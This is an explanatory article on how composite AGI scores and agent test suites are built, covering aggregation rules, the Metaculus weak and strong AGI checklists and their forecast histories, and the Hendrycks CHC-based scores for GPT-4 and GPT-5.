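# Composite scores for AGI progress and test suites for autonomous agents: how they are built and what a pass mark would mean

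## What a composite AGI score is made of

A composite score is one number or verdict made from the results of several different tests. Universities use such scores to decide who graduates, and international bodies use them to rank countries by competitiveness or innovation. Forecasters and AI researchers now build them to estimate how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system with roughly human breadth and level of ability. Each score uses its own exact definition of AGI, so readers learn very little from a claim that a system "is AGI", or is halfway there, until they know which definition was used and how the score was calculated.

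The term AGI is older than the attempts to score it. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997, and Shane Legg, one of the paper's authors, coined it again in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. Companies later adopted the term, and its meaning shifted. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American, Musser describes how people came to conflate breadth of ability with level of ability, although the two vary independently: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He was responding to OpenAI's statement that AGI may have arrived, or be close, with its model GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026.

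### Why anyone combines tests

No single test covers general ability. A system can excel at visual puzzles and still forget what a user told it last week. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that popular tests of abstract intelligence, including the ARC puzzles, fail to predict how well language models summarise, answer questions or write code. They prefer to measure generality directly, as breadth and reliability across many tasks. Burnell and colleagues also favour a broad set of tests, but they start from psychology, with a list of ten human cognitive faculties. They hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any one of these will fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but acknowledge that researchers still have to show this link empirically.

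Metaculus, a website where people put probabilities on future events, needs every question to have a definite answer. People could honestly disagree about the answer to "When will AGI arrive?", so each question carries resolution criteria, the written conditions under which the platform declares it answered. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* use a check from Phil Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting: could a clairvoyant say definitively how the question turns out?

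Even ordinary words can fail that check. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, because the bet hadn't defined "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant", and an arbiter had to settle it. "General intelligence" is a much vaguer term, so it would also fail the check without a definition.

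*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests one strong claim against several families of AGI definition. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A definition based on task performance could support the claim. Definitions based on a profile of human abilities, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, did not support it. Economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that the systems replace human labour. One author did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results carry limited weight and are dated. The differences between them matter more, because the claim and the evidence were the same under every definition.

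A fixed list of tests turns that kind of argument about words into a more visible one about which tests belong on the list.

### Two invented systems

This example scores two imaginary AI systems on four components, each from 0 to 100. A component is any one test, ability or criterion that enters a composite. Reasoning means solving unfamiliar puzzles. Robotic work means doing physical chores through a robot. Continual learning means gaining knowledge or skill from experience after training and keeping it for later use. Autonomous tasks are long computer jobs that the system finishes without help.

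| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 95 | 68 |
| Robotic work | 40 | 62 |
| Continual learning | 75 | 64 |
| Autonomous tasks | 90 | 70 |
| Average | 75 | 66 |
| Lowest component | 40 | 62 |

Two panels of judges accept the same measurements in the table but use different pass marks. The first declares AGI when the average reaches 70, so System A passes and System B fails. The second requires at least 60 on every component, so System B passes and System A fails because of its score on robotic work.

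They differ in their aggregation rule, which turns component results into the composite. An average is a compensatory rule because a high score in one component can make up for a low score in another, as System A's 95 in reasoning does for its 40 with the robot. "Every component at least 60" is a conjunctive rule, under which each component must reach its own minimum, however high the others are. Examiners have long faced this choice, and the *Cut Scores Primer* from ETS, the American testing organisation, lists it among the issues in setting a passing score.

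Which rule is correct depends on what the score is used for. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, accepts trade-offs between components in an index that only describes, but rejects them where the intended use contains a bottleneck. System A's clumsiness with a robot hardly matters to a firm that wants help with desk research, but it matters a great deal to the claim that the system can do more or less whatever a person can, because being excellent at puzzles doesn't help it load a dishwasher. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging in AGI scores for the same reason, since an average lets exceptional performance in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another.

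### The other choices behind the number

The aggregation rule is the most visible choice in a composite score, but the designer makes several others first, and some of them can overturn the result just as easily.

If robotic work is left out, System A's average rises to 86.7 and its lowest component score to 75, so it passes under both rules. Researchers disagree about whether to include physical skills. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) deliberately excludes them to measure only mental abilities, whereas Burnell and colleagues include motor control in their taxonomy. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for people who rank countries, advises designers to start from what is desirable to measure rather than from the available data. That advice is hard to follow here because a text test costs far less to run than a trial with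 a robot.

A component's test may also measure less than its label suggests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks to see whether tests of supposedly similar concepts correlate and whether tests of different concepts can be told apart. The benchmarks often did not fully specify the concept they were meant to measure, which hindered the analysis in some cases.

Each component then needs a score, which might be the share of tasks solved, a yes or no, or the share of people the system beats. The score depends on the harness, the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions during a test. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including the harness, but concede that this can be like concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. In their example, a search tool turns a test of memory for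 historical events into a test of searching.

Calling a score "human level" requires a reference population, the group whose performance defines that level, and a human baseline, the measured result of actual people on the same test. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions and with the same tools as the AI system. Other designers choose skilled professionals. A system that solves 80 problems out of 100 might beat most adults but few engineers, so the choice of people can change a score as much as a better model would. Aguilera Briones points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort.

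Raw results also arrive in different units, and the designer must put them on a common scale before adding them up. A frequent method, which the OECD manual calls Min-Max, fixes a lowest and a highest value for each component and records how far along the range a result falls:

scaled score = 100 × (result − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose the autonomous-task component is based on a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. System A manages nine-hour tasks and System B seven-hour tasks, and the designer set the range from zero to ten hours, which gives scores of 90 and 70. If the designer had put the top of the range at twenty hours, the scores would be 45 and 35, and the averages would drop to 63.75 and 57.25. Both systems would then fail under both rules, even though their abilities had not changed. Reynolds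 adds that even when two components both range from zero to one, a gain of 0.05 in law may not represent as much improvement as a gain of 0.05 in quantitative work, and no formula removes this doubt.

Weights are also "essentially value judgements", as the OECD manual puts it, even when they are equal. If robotic work counts double in the invented example, System A's average falls to 68, below the mark of 70. System B overtakes System A only once robotic work carries about 47% of the total weight. A designer who includes two closely correlated reasoning tests in effect counts reasoning twice, even if the stated weights are equal.

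The last two parts are the pass mark, the value at or above which a system has met the standard, and the judge who applies it. Burnell and colleagues describe one hypothetical system that beats the human median on all ten faculties and another that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. Someone could defend either as the human level, though the two are very far apart. Metaculus asks in its approval checklist whether a question's resolution rests solely with Metaculus administrators or with an outside party. Aguilera Briones would go further and record who wrote the criterion, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who may revise the threshold. He thinks a company's profiting from a definition doesn't make it false but does make it less independent, much as a safety standard would be less independent if the firm it regulates wrote it.

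### Measuring progress and declaring a threshold passed

People use composite scores for two purposes that favor different designs. One is to measure progress, meaning whether this year's system is more general than last year's and by how much. The other is to declare that a system has passed a threshold.

The invented systems show that an average and a pass rule can respond very differently to the same change in scores. If System A climbs to 100 in both reasoning and autonomous tasks, its average rises from 75 to 78.75. That is real progress, but the system is no closer to passing a rule that requires 60 with the robot. If System B scored 59 for robotic work in the spring and 62 in the autumn, its average rose by only three quarters of a point, but it went from failing that rule to passing it. Burnell and colleagues note that the same system can give very different results when it repeats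 a complex task, so a change that small might be noise.

A measure of progress has to distinguish between systems at every level of ability. Metaculus considered an annual AGI benchmarking event for this purpose, with new tasks each year that developers would not see in advance. It wanted to rank systems quantitatively by generality, with enough sensitivity to separate even weak systems, rather than classify each as "general or not". The results would still have been used in one-year forecasting questions. A threshold test, by contrast, only needs to be precise near its pass mark. This is why saturation affects the two uses differently. A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart. It then fails as a measure of progress, but it can still show whether a system has reached a pass mark well below the ceiling.

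Tracking progress may not require a single number. The OECD manual quotes an old dispute between "aggregators", who value a single summary number because it captures something real and attracts attention, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they find the weights arbitrary. Burnell and colleagues stop at an ability profile, which gives a system's scores on several abilities without combining them. A profile would show at a glance that System A is weak with robots, but someone would still have to choose a rule for when a forecasting platform should close its question.

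### Checklists, averages and scales

The instruments in use fall into three families:

- Checklists name several criteria and declare success when a system has met all of them, as in the Metaculus questions on AGI.
- Averages over abilities divide general intelligence into parts, score each part against people and add up the results, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with ten abilities from a psychological theory.
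- Statistical scales use a fitted model to place systems on one line according to their results on many benchmarks, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI.

Agentic suites span all of these. They are sets of multi-step tasks that a system must complete by acting in software or another environment, and designers of AGI composites use them for components like the "autonomous tasks" above. A suite is usually a composite itself. AgentBench, for example, includes tasks ranging from operating systems to web shopping. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of risk and security in AI agents, advises reading composite scores for agents alongside a breakdown by category, since a single number can hide specific weaknesses.

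The suite in *1GC-7RC* (2026) gives AI agents seven research challenges and one graphics card. It computes the agent's improvement on each task as a fraction of a baseline score, then averages the seven fractions. Raising a success rate from 10% to 20% therefore counts as a 100% improvement, while raising one from 80% to 88% counts as 10%, although the two gains are nearly equal in percentage points. If the task is to reduce an error, the improvement can't exceed 100%, because an error can't fall below zero, but a task with a low baseline and a high maximum score can show an improvement of several hundred percent. A few such tasks could dominate the mean even though all seven have the same weight. A checklist may set a minimum score for every suite, but if a suite is scored this way, a strong result on one of its tasks can still offset a failure on another.

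## Checklists that settle forecasting questions

Metaculus has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive. Each defines AGI by four criteria and stays open until a single system meets all of them. Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, opened the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on January 18, 2020. The harder one, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), followed on August 23. Forecasters often call them the weak and strong AGI questions.

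### The weak AGI question

An older version of this question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, did not include the word "weakly". The author set out to define AGI itself, though he granted that his bar was arguably a little lower than that of a separate question about machines matching humans in an adversarial test. He chose four tasks that he thought a typical college-educated person could easily complete.

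One of the four criteria is a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The system must reliably pass at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a program that judges can't tell apart from a person in typed conversation. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is the hardest criterion because it alone is adversarial. A judge who notices something odd can keep pressing on it. Commercial chatbots also refuse some requests in a recognisable way, so a judge might identify one by asking how to make a chemical weapon, however capable it is. Passing therefore requires someone to build, or at least adapt, a system that will play a human convincingly.

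The system must also score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which identifying what a pronoun refers to takes some everyday knowledge. In "the vase didn't fit in the box because it was too big", "it" refers to the vase, but if "big" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the box. The author suggested Winogrande, a later data set of the same kind, or any comparable data set on which people score at least 90%.

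The mathematics criterion uses the SAT, a US college admission test. Working only from images of the exam pages, the system must reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section, which in 2016 meant a score of 600. Its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, but other mathematics problems are allowed. The 75th percentile is hard to reconcile with the idea that a typical graduate could do all of this easily, since about three quarters of test takers scored below it.

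Finally, the system must learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari game, from the screen images and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. This is the only criterion on the list that limits how much practice the system gets to learn something new. The limit covers only this game, so a developer could first train the system at length on very similar games without exceeding it.

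### The strong AGI question

The strong question has a broader list and a vaguer human standard. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet play money on future events, preserves an older wording in full. It describes the four criteria as "completable by at least some humans". Those humans could be far more capable than a typical graduate, so the phrase rules out little more than superhuman tasks.

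The Turing test here lasts two hours, and the participants can send each other text, images and audio files. Its judges are instructed to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to try to expose the machine.

The robotic criterion is the only one on either list that requires a physical body. A system with suitable actuators and human-readable instructions must autonomously assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.

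The strong question measures knowledge with a multiple-choice test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers many fields. It also has a physical requirement, which Hendrycks's own definition of AGI excludes.

The last criterion is programming. The system's first answer must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, another collection by Hendrycks and colleagues. The system can't generate several programs and submit the best one. The strict form of the score also gives no credit for a program that passes only some of a problem's checks.

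### What counts as evidence, and who rules

Both questions require a "unified" system, one integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or to report its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs wired together for the occasion. It is explicitly not meant as an extra test of introspection, so the explanation doesn't have to match how the system reached its answer.

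The strong question requires the system to pass the Turing test "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus' administrators consider the test well designed. One successful assembly of the car is also enough. A system that fools its judges in one session out of five could therefore qualify, though most people wouldn't call it reliable.

Under both questions, developers can make a "confident credible statement" that their system can meet the criteria instead of demonstrating it publicly. This makes the questions easier to resolve, but it leaves certification to the party with the most to gain from it, the arrangement that Aguilera Briones warned about. OpenAI's remark that AGI may have arrived with GPT-6 Astra doesn't meet the condition, because the company would have to vouch for the four listed abilities, not for AGI in some sense of its own. Metaculus has separate questions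 about whether developers will claim AGI, and these are much easier to resolve. One asked whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of GPT-5's release that the model was AGI, and Metaculus resolved it as No.

Disputes over the weak question go to a panel made up of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses in good faith, and the majority decides. The same kind of panel has a larger role in the strong question, which is resolved by whichever comes first: a demonstration, a developer's statement or a majority vote of the panel. In both cases the author holds one vote and picks the other two voters, and a forecaster would have to predict the panel's decision as well as the technology's progress.

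The date that counts is the day a talk, paper, press release or other public report first described the system and its capabilities, even if the judgement that it qualifies comes later. A panel in 2028 could in principle rule that a system first described in 2026 had met the criteria, and the correct forecast would then have been 2026.

### The 75% floor that disappeared

Manifold's copy of the strong question requires at least 75% accuracy in every subject of the Hendrycks question set and a mean of 90% across all subjects. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which stores the Metaculus text as of March 15, 2026, has only the 90% mean. Metaculus had therefore dropped the 75% minimum by that day. Neither text gives a date or reason for the change.

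Without the floor, this component is purely compensatory, meaning that high scores in some subjects can offset low scores in others, even though the rest of the checklist is conjunctive and requires a pass on every item. With fifty equally weighted subjects, a system could score 92% in forty-nine and zero in the fiftieth, and its mean would still be just over 90%. A floor is meant to catch that kind of gap, although real systems are unlikely to fail in such a clear-cut way.

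Forecasts made before and after the change don't strictly refer to the same event either. The difference may be small in practice, since a system that averages 90% may well reach 75% everywhere, and the car and the two-hour conversation are probably harder. The change does put Manifold's traders in an awkward position, because their market is supposed to follow Metaculus but still lists a rule that Metaculus no longer uses.

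### The forecasts over time

Metaculus combines its users' predictions into a community median, the date by which the question has a 50% chance of resolving under the combined forecast. The table lists the medians on the days for which copies exist. The 2022 figures come from Hadshar, who wrote up a forecasting tournament held that year with the Forecasting Research Institute. The March 2026 figures come from copies kept by Longterm Wiki, and the rest come from Metaculus' own pages.

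| Date of the copy | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| February 22, 2025 | – | April 4, 2030 |
| August 9, 2025 | – | July 2032 |
| October 30, 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 15, 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| March 20, 2026 | April 11, 2028 | August 2032 |
| July 26, 2026 | August 23, 2028 | October 2032 |
| Uncertain, after mid-May 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |

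The copy in the last row is probably the newest, but its date is uncertain. It shows a question about gas storage on May 15, 2026 as already resolved, so it can't be older than that. If it dates from after July 26, forecasters have brought the weak median forward by almost a year and the strong one by almost two.

The median forecast for the strong question moved more than three years later between February and October 2025. In February, the middle half of the forecast already ran from October 2026 to April 2038. The median of such a wide distribution can move a lot even if forecasters change their views only slightly.

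The median forecast for the weak question moved from October 2027 to August 2028 in about nine months, even though AI systems kept improving on test after test. One explanation is that the forecast now depends mainly on whether anyone will bother to put one system through all four tests under the stated conditions, rather than on what the systems can do.

Some of the numbers fit this. The weak question's median was just under two years away in October 2025 and just over two years away in both March and July 2026. The median wait stays constant like this when an event has roughly the same chance of happening every year, about 29% for a two-year wait. One might forecast that way if the event depended on somebody getting round to an unrewarding chore, but the wait for a steadily advancing technology should usually shrink. Between October and March, the strong question's median also moved about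 ten months earlier, while the weak one moved about six months later. General pessimism about AI progress would have pushed both later. Metaculus's removal of the 75% floor could account for part of this difference, though, if it happened during those months.

Comments on such questions also give the explanation some support. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened when the Metaculus median stood at October 18, 2025. One trader bet on No and cited *Montezuma's Revenge* and the unified system as reasons, not any general doubt about AI. The comment could mean either that the tasks are too hard or that nobody will attempt them together. The limit on SAT exams is clearer evidence for the second reading. A leading lab has little reason to keep old exam papers out of its training data for the sake of a forecasting question, and labs seldom publish what they train on. A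 system could therefore be far better at mathematics than the criterion requires and still not qualify, or qualify without public evidence that it does.

Other evidence weakens the explanation. The developers could resolve the question with a credible statement, so a joint public test isn't strictly necessary. The date that counts is when the system became public, so testing an existing system late needn't make the resolution date later. Forecasters who push their dates back only because nobody has run the test may be misreading the rules, although the phrase about a system "and its capabilities" leaves some room for argument over what the public report has to contain.

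Two Metaculus questions about single tests were still open in November 2025. *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020) then had a median forecast of January 5, 2026, and *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) had one of April 29, 2026. The game question is harder than the checklist's version, since it allows under 30 minutes of learning instead of 100 hours. Still, it seems that resolution can lag, or a requirement can stay unmet, even when a question does not require passing four tests together.

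The undated copy is also relevant here. If the weak median did drop by almost a year after July 2026, forecasters were responding to something, and a forecast based only on "nobody will organise it" should not have changed without news that somebody would. The odd conditions probably account for some of the delay, but we can't tell from the comments how much, because a few commenters don't represent about 1,800 forecasters.

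### Other lists with other rules

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record on shorter-range questions) and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and trying to persuade one another. Hadshar reports that the tournament's question on advanced AI borrowed from both Metaculus lists. It kept the two-hour adversarial Turing test, the questions across many fields and the APPS problems, but replaced the model car, the only criterion that needs a robot, with *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours or less.

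The tournament's forecasts were later than Metaculus's, although one would expect earlier dates for a list without the robot. Its superforecasters gave a median of 2060 and its experts 2046, compared with 2040 for the strong question on Metaculus on the day the tournament closed. Only 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts answered, and their ranges were very wide, with the superforecasters' 90% interval running from 2035 to 2120. Still, the choice of forecasters seems to have mattered more than whether the list included the toy Ferrari task or the video game.

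The tournament also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, using his judgment in place of a checklist. The superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance of happening by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, while the experts gave it 45.5% and 85%. This kind of question avoids arguments about which tests to include, but forecasters are then partly predicting one man's opinions.

A bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AGI, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, uses a longer list and a looser rule. It concerns the state of AI at the end of 2027, and Brundage needs eight of these ten tasks to be within reach:

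- follow a new film, including its plot twists and the characters' motives
- do the same with a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without making things up
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write books of Pulitzer quality, with little or no human help
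- write screenplays of Oscar quality, also with little or no help
- make scientific discoveries of Nobel quality, again with little or no help
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Requiring eight passes out of ten falls between requiring all ten and averaging the scores. AI may fail any two tasks completely, but doing brilliantly at one task doesn't make up for a third failure. Most adults can do some of the tasks, such as following a film. Three others are at the level of a major prize, which almost no one could manage, and at least one of those has to be among the eight. Brundage could therefore lose even if most people would call the AI general. The weak question has the opposite problem, because its requirements are much lower.

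### Whether four narrow tests add up to generality

Critics of the Metaculus questions say that the criteria are indicators of AGI, not a definition of it. Apart from the Turing test, the weak list consists of a pronoun exercise, a school mathematics exam and one video game. Competence at these doesn't imply competence at anything else. Training a system for a known list of tasks is easier than building one that can handle unfamiliar tasks, and a lab that wanted publicity could deliberately train for the list. The tasks are also short, so a system might complete all of them and still be unable to finish an office project that takes several weeks.

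Defenders reply by pointing to the "unified" clause and to the wording "a single system applicable to many problems". They argue that the tasks differ so much that a single system able to handle all of them must be able to handle many others too. They can add that nobody seems to have built such a system just to win the question.

The reply works against a collection of separate programs with a switch to choose between them, but less well against a single neural network that has had extra training on each listed task. Such a network has no detachable *Montezuma* part and can describe what it is doing, so it would arguably satisfy the clause without getting any better at chess or tax returns. The clause is meant to ensure that the system applies to many problems, but the list has no fifth, unannounced problem to test this. The Marcus–Brundage list is stronger on this point, at least for games,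 because developers can't prepare a system for "almost any new video game" the way they can for one famous old console game.

The tournament's forecasters seem to have thought that meeting the checklist would fall well short of AGI in a stronger sense. Hadshar reports that a survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The 78 superforecasters who answered put the chance of this by 2070 at 13%, although the superforecasters' median date for meeting the checklist was 2060. The 59 experts who answered put the chance at 25%, against a median checklist date of 2046. The gap between the two sets of forecasts is very large, but its exact size is unreliable because the groups answering the two questions weren't identical, the survey carried no incentives, and part of it took place after ChatGPT came out.

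Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% probability on the system that settles the strong question not deserving the name AGI. This is weak evidence about anything except that some people have this worry, because very few people have traded on the market and its creator will resolve it by whether they feel comfortable calling the system AGI.

The checklists can also reject highly capable software. Software that could do all the world's desk work would fail the strong question if it couldn't control a robot well enough to build the car, and it would fail either question if its developers refused to let it pose as a person. Errors in the checklists may also affect other forecasts. Metaculus also has a question on how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, with a median forecast of 28.1. If a system tuned to four small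 tasks counted as weak AGI, the wait might look long for reasons that had little to do with superintelligence.

### The yearly test that Metaculus considered

Metaculus once considered an annual benchmarking event whose unseen tasks would have dealt with some of this. It took the idea of unseen tasks from the AI researcher François Chollet, who distinguishes performance on tasks that a system's developers could prepare for from performance on tasks that are new to the developers as well. The event was also meant to give researchers a shared picture of where AGI stood, and to give forecasters feedback every year instead of after decades. Metaculus hoped to learn where the first AGI systems would be strong or weak, too.

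The main objection, from a commenter associated with Rethink Priorities, was that a well-publicised yearly score would give developers a target and speed up AI capabilities, because people are good at making numbers go up. At least three others at or around the organisation shared the worry, all with low confidence. They also saw benefits in making forecasts easier to resolve and revealing hidden capabilities. Metaculus called the concern valid. Its representative thought that nothing should go ahead without a careful look at the consequences, probably with the help of forecasting, and the views of several disinterested parties.

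The plan's fate is unclear. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, a benchmark that measures how accurately AI systems predict real events, which is one ability rather than generality. Like the older proposal, it has the advantage that developers can't train on answers that don't exist yet. FutureEval runs the major models on Metaculus questions with a standard prompt, holds tournaments for forecasting bots with $175,000 a year in prizes, and compares the results with those of the Metaculus community and a selected group of professional forecasters. At launch, the professionals were still ahead. AI systems were then projected to overtake the wider community by April 2026 and the professionals by the middle of 2027.

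## Scores built from a theory of human abilities

One forecaster chose the tasks on the Metaculus lists, and it's hard to see why they include a video game but not a memory test. Psychologists have worked for more than a century on the related problem of how to test a person's mental abilities without missing an important one. Two groups of AI researchers have borrowed from their work. Hendrycks and colleagues use a theory of human intelligence to produce a percentage score. Google DeepMind draws more widely on psychology and neuroscience and gives no total score.

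### From sixteen abilities to ten

The percentage is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which rests on correlations between test scores. Suppose a few thousand people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation and jigsaw-like puzzles. People who know many words tend to know many facts, and people who can rotate shapes in their heads tend to be good at the puzzles, but vocabulary is less closely linked to mental rotation. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few hidden variables, or factors, that could explain such a pattern. Here it might find two, which a psychologist might call "knowledge" and "visual processing".

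CHC theory arranges the results of many such analyses in three layers. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises a version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, with over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and a single general factor, *g*, at the top. The general factor reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do fairly well on others.

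Hendrycks and colleagues regard CHC as the best-validated model of human intelligence. They note that the publishers of almost all major individual intelligence tests have revised those tests to reflect the model, and they also cite its critics. McGrew is one of the paper's 33 authors.

Comparing his table of 16 broad abilities with the AGI paper shows roughly how they became ten. The AGI version drops the five that concern the body: smell, touch, the sense of movement, physical coordination and speed of movement. It also merges general with specialist knowledge, and mental speed with reaction time, but splits long-term memory into storage and retrieval.

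Splitting long-term memory into storage and retrieval follows newer versions of CHC, but because each ability is worth 10%, it makes long-term memory worth 20% of the score. If storage and retrieval counted together as one of nine equally weighted abilities, GPT-5's score would be about 61% instead of 57%. Aguilera Briones draws a related distinction between the theory, which psychologists developed for reasons unrelated to AI, and the later decisions about adapting tests, weighting them and certifying the results. The theory's long record doesn't show that those decisions are sound.

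### How reasoning earns its points

The paper divides each ability into parts, splits the ability's ten points among them and describes tasks that would earn those points. On-the-spot reasoning, which CHC calls fluid reasoning, means solving new problems where habits and learned routines don't work. It has five parts.

| Part | Points available | Test | Result required | GPT-5's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
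| Deduction | 2 | LogiQA 2.0 | 86% | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | Raven's Progressive Matrices | 90th percentile of people for full points | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | FANToM and ToMBench | 87.5% and 85.4% | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | Natural Plan and PlanBench BlocksWorld | 90% on both | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | Fewer than 15 errors | 0 |

The deduction questions are logic puzzles in words. For example, the system gets a few facts about who knows whom and must work out who has a master's degree and comes from Shanghai. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know and believe. In one sample question, a shopper picks up a can of crisps that have gone mouldy, and the system must say whether she is likely to know about the mould. In the card-sorting test, the system is told only whether each choice was right. It must infer the rule from this feedback, then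 abandon it when the rule changes without warning.

Induction means finding the rule behind a pattern. In Raven's matrices, a well-known set of puzzles, the test taker picks the piece that completes a grid of shapes. The induction test uses two private sets, each available in pictures and in words, and compares the system with a human population. For each format, a result below the human median earns no points, one from the median up to the 90th percentile earns one point, and anything higher earns two.

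*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) offers a likely explanation for GPT-5's two points out of four. Khoja also co-wrote the AGI paper. Leading models did worse than most people when shown the puzzles as images, but scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a description in words, which put the best of them ahead of most people. The models seem to have more trouble seeing the puzzles than solving them, but the missing points lower GPT-5's reasoning score.

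Scoring in steps also hides some progress. A system that rises from the 49th to the 51st percentile gains a point, while one that rises from the 51st to the 89th gains nothing. Visual reasoning, a part of another ability, is worth either two points or none and requires more than 80% on each of five benchmarks. On a subset of one of these, a test of spatial reasoning called SPACE, Khoja and Hiscott report 43.8% for GPT-4o, a later relative of GPT-4, and 70.8% for GPT-5, while people average 88.9%. The improvement of 27 percentage points added nothing to the score. So although the total is an average, some of its parts give no points unless a system passes every benchmark in them.

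The paper relates induction to the well-known ARC puzzles and adaptation to their third version, ARC-AGI-3. Together, induction and adaptation are worth only five points out of 100.

### Who would score 100%?

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, but their tests require different levels of education or skill. For verbal fluency, such as listing uses for a pencil in a minute, the system has to match a typical well-educated adult. To get full points on Raven's matrices, it has to beat about nine people in ten. Science requires the top grade in two subjects on Advanced Placement exams, which American school students take for college credit, and full points in algebra and geometry require solving competition-level problems.

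Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree wouldn't guarantee it. Very few graduates would get top marks in chemistry, memorise a short proof and also tell which of two musical notes is higher. The published results cover two AI models and no people, so we can't tell whether a typical graduate would score 95% or 70%. It is therefore hard to interpret 57% as "a little over halfway to a person". Burnell and colleagues also think that earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including Hendrycks's, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

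### GPT-4 and GPT-5

These are the scores for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from August 2025. Every ability is worth ten points, so the last line is also the percentage.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
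| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in active attention | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
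| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Ten of the 30 additional points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Another 13 came from reasoning and mathematics. Reading and writing improved partly because GPT-5 could take in longer documents and was better at handling individual letters, which GPT-4 had handled too poorly to proofread well.

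The speed score didn't improve. GPT-5 reads, writes and calculates much faster than a person, but both models already had the three points available for those skills, and there is no extra credit for being superhuman. GPT-5 lost the other seven points because it was slow with images, sound and a computer mouse. The retrieval score stayed at four because both models often made things up. The paper allows a hallucination rate of less than 5% on SimpleQA, a test with very specific factual questions, while GPT-5's rate was over 30%, according to Khoja and Hiscott. They add that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less, so even in 2025 GPT-5's score didn't summarize what AI could do.

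On August 19, 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody else seems to have published a full set of scores for a model released in 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still uses the figures from the 2025 paper.

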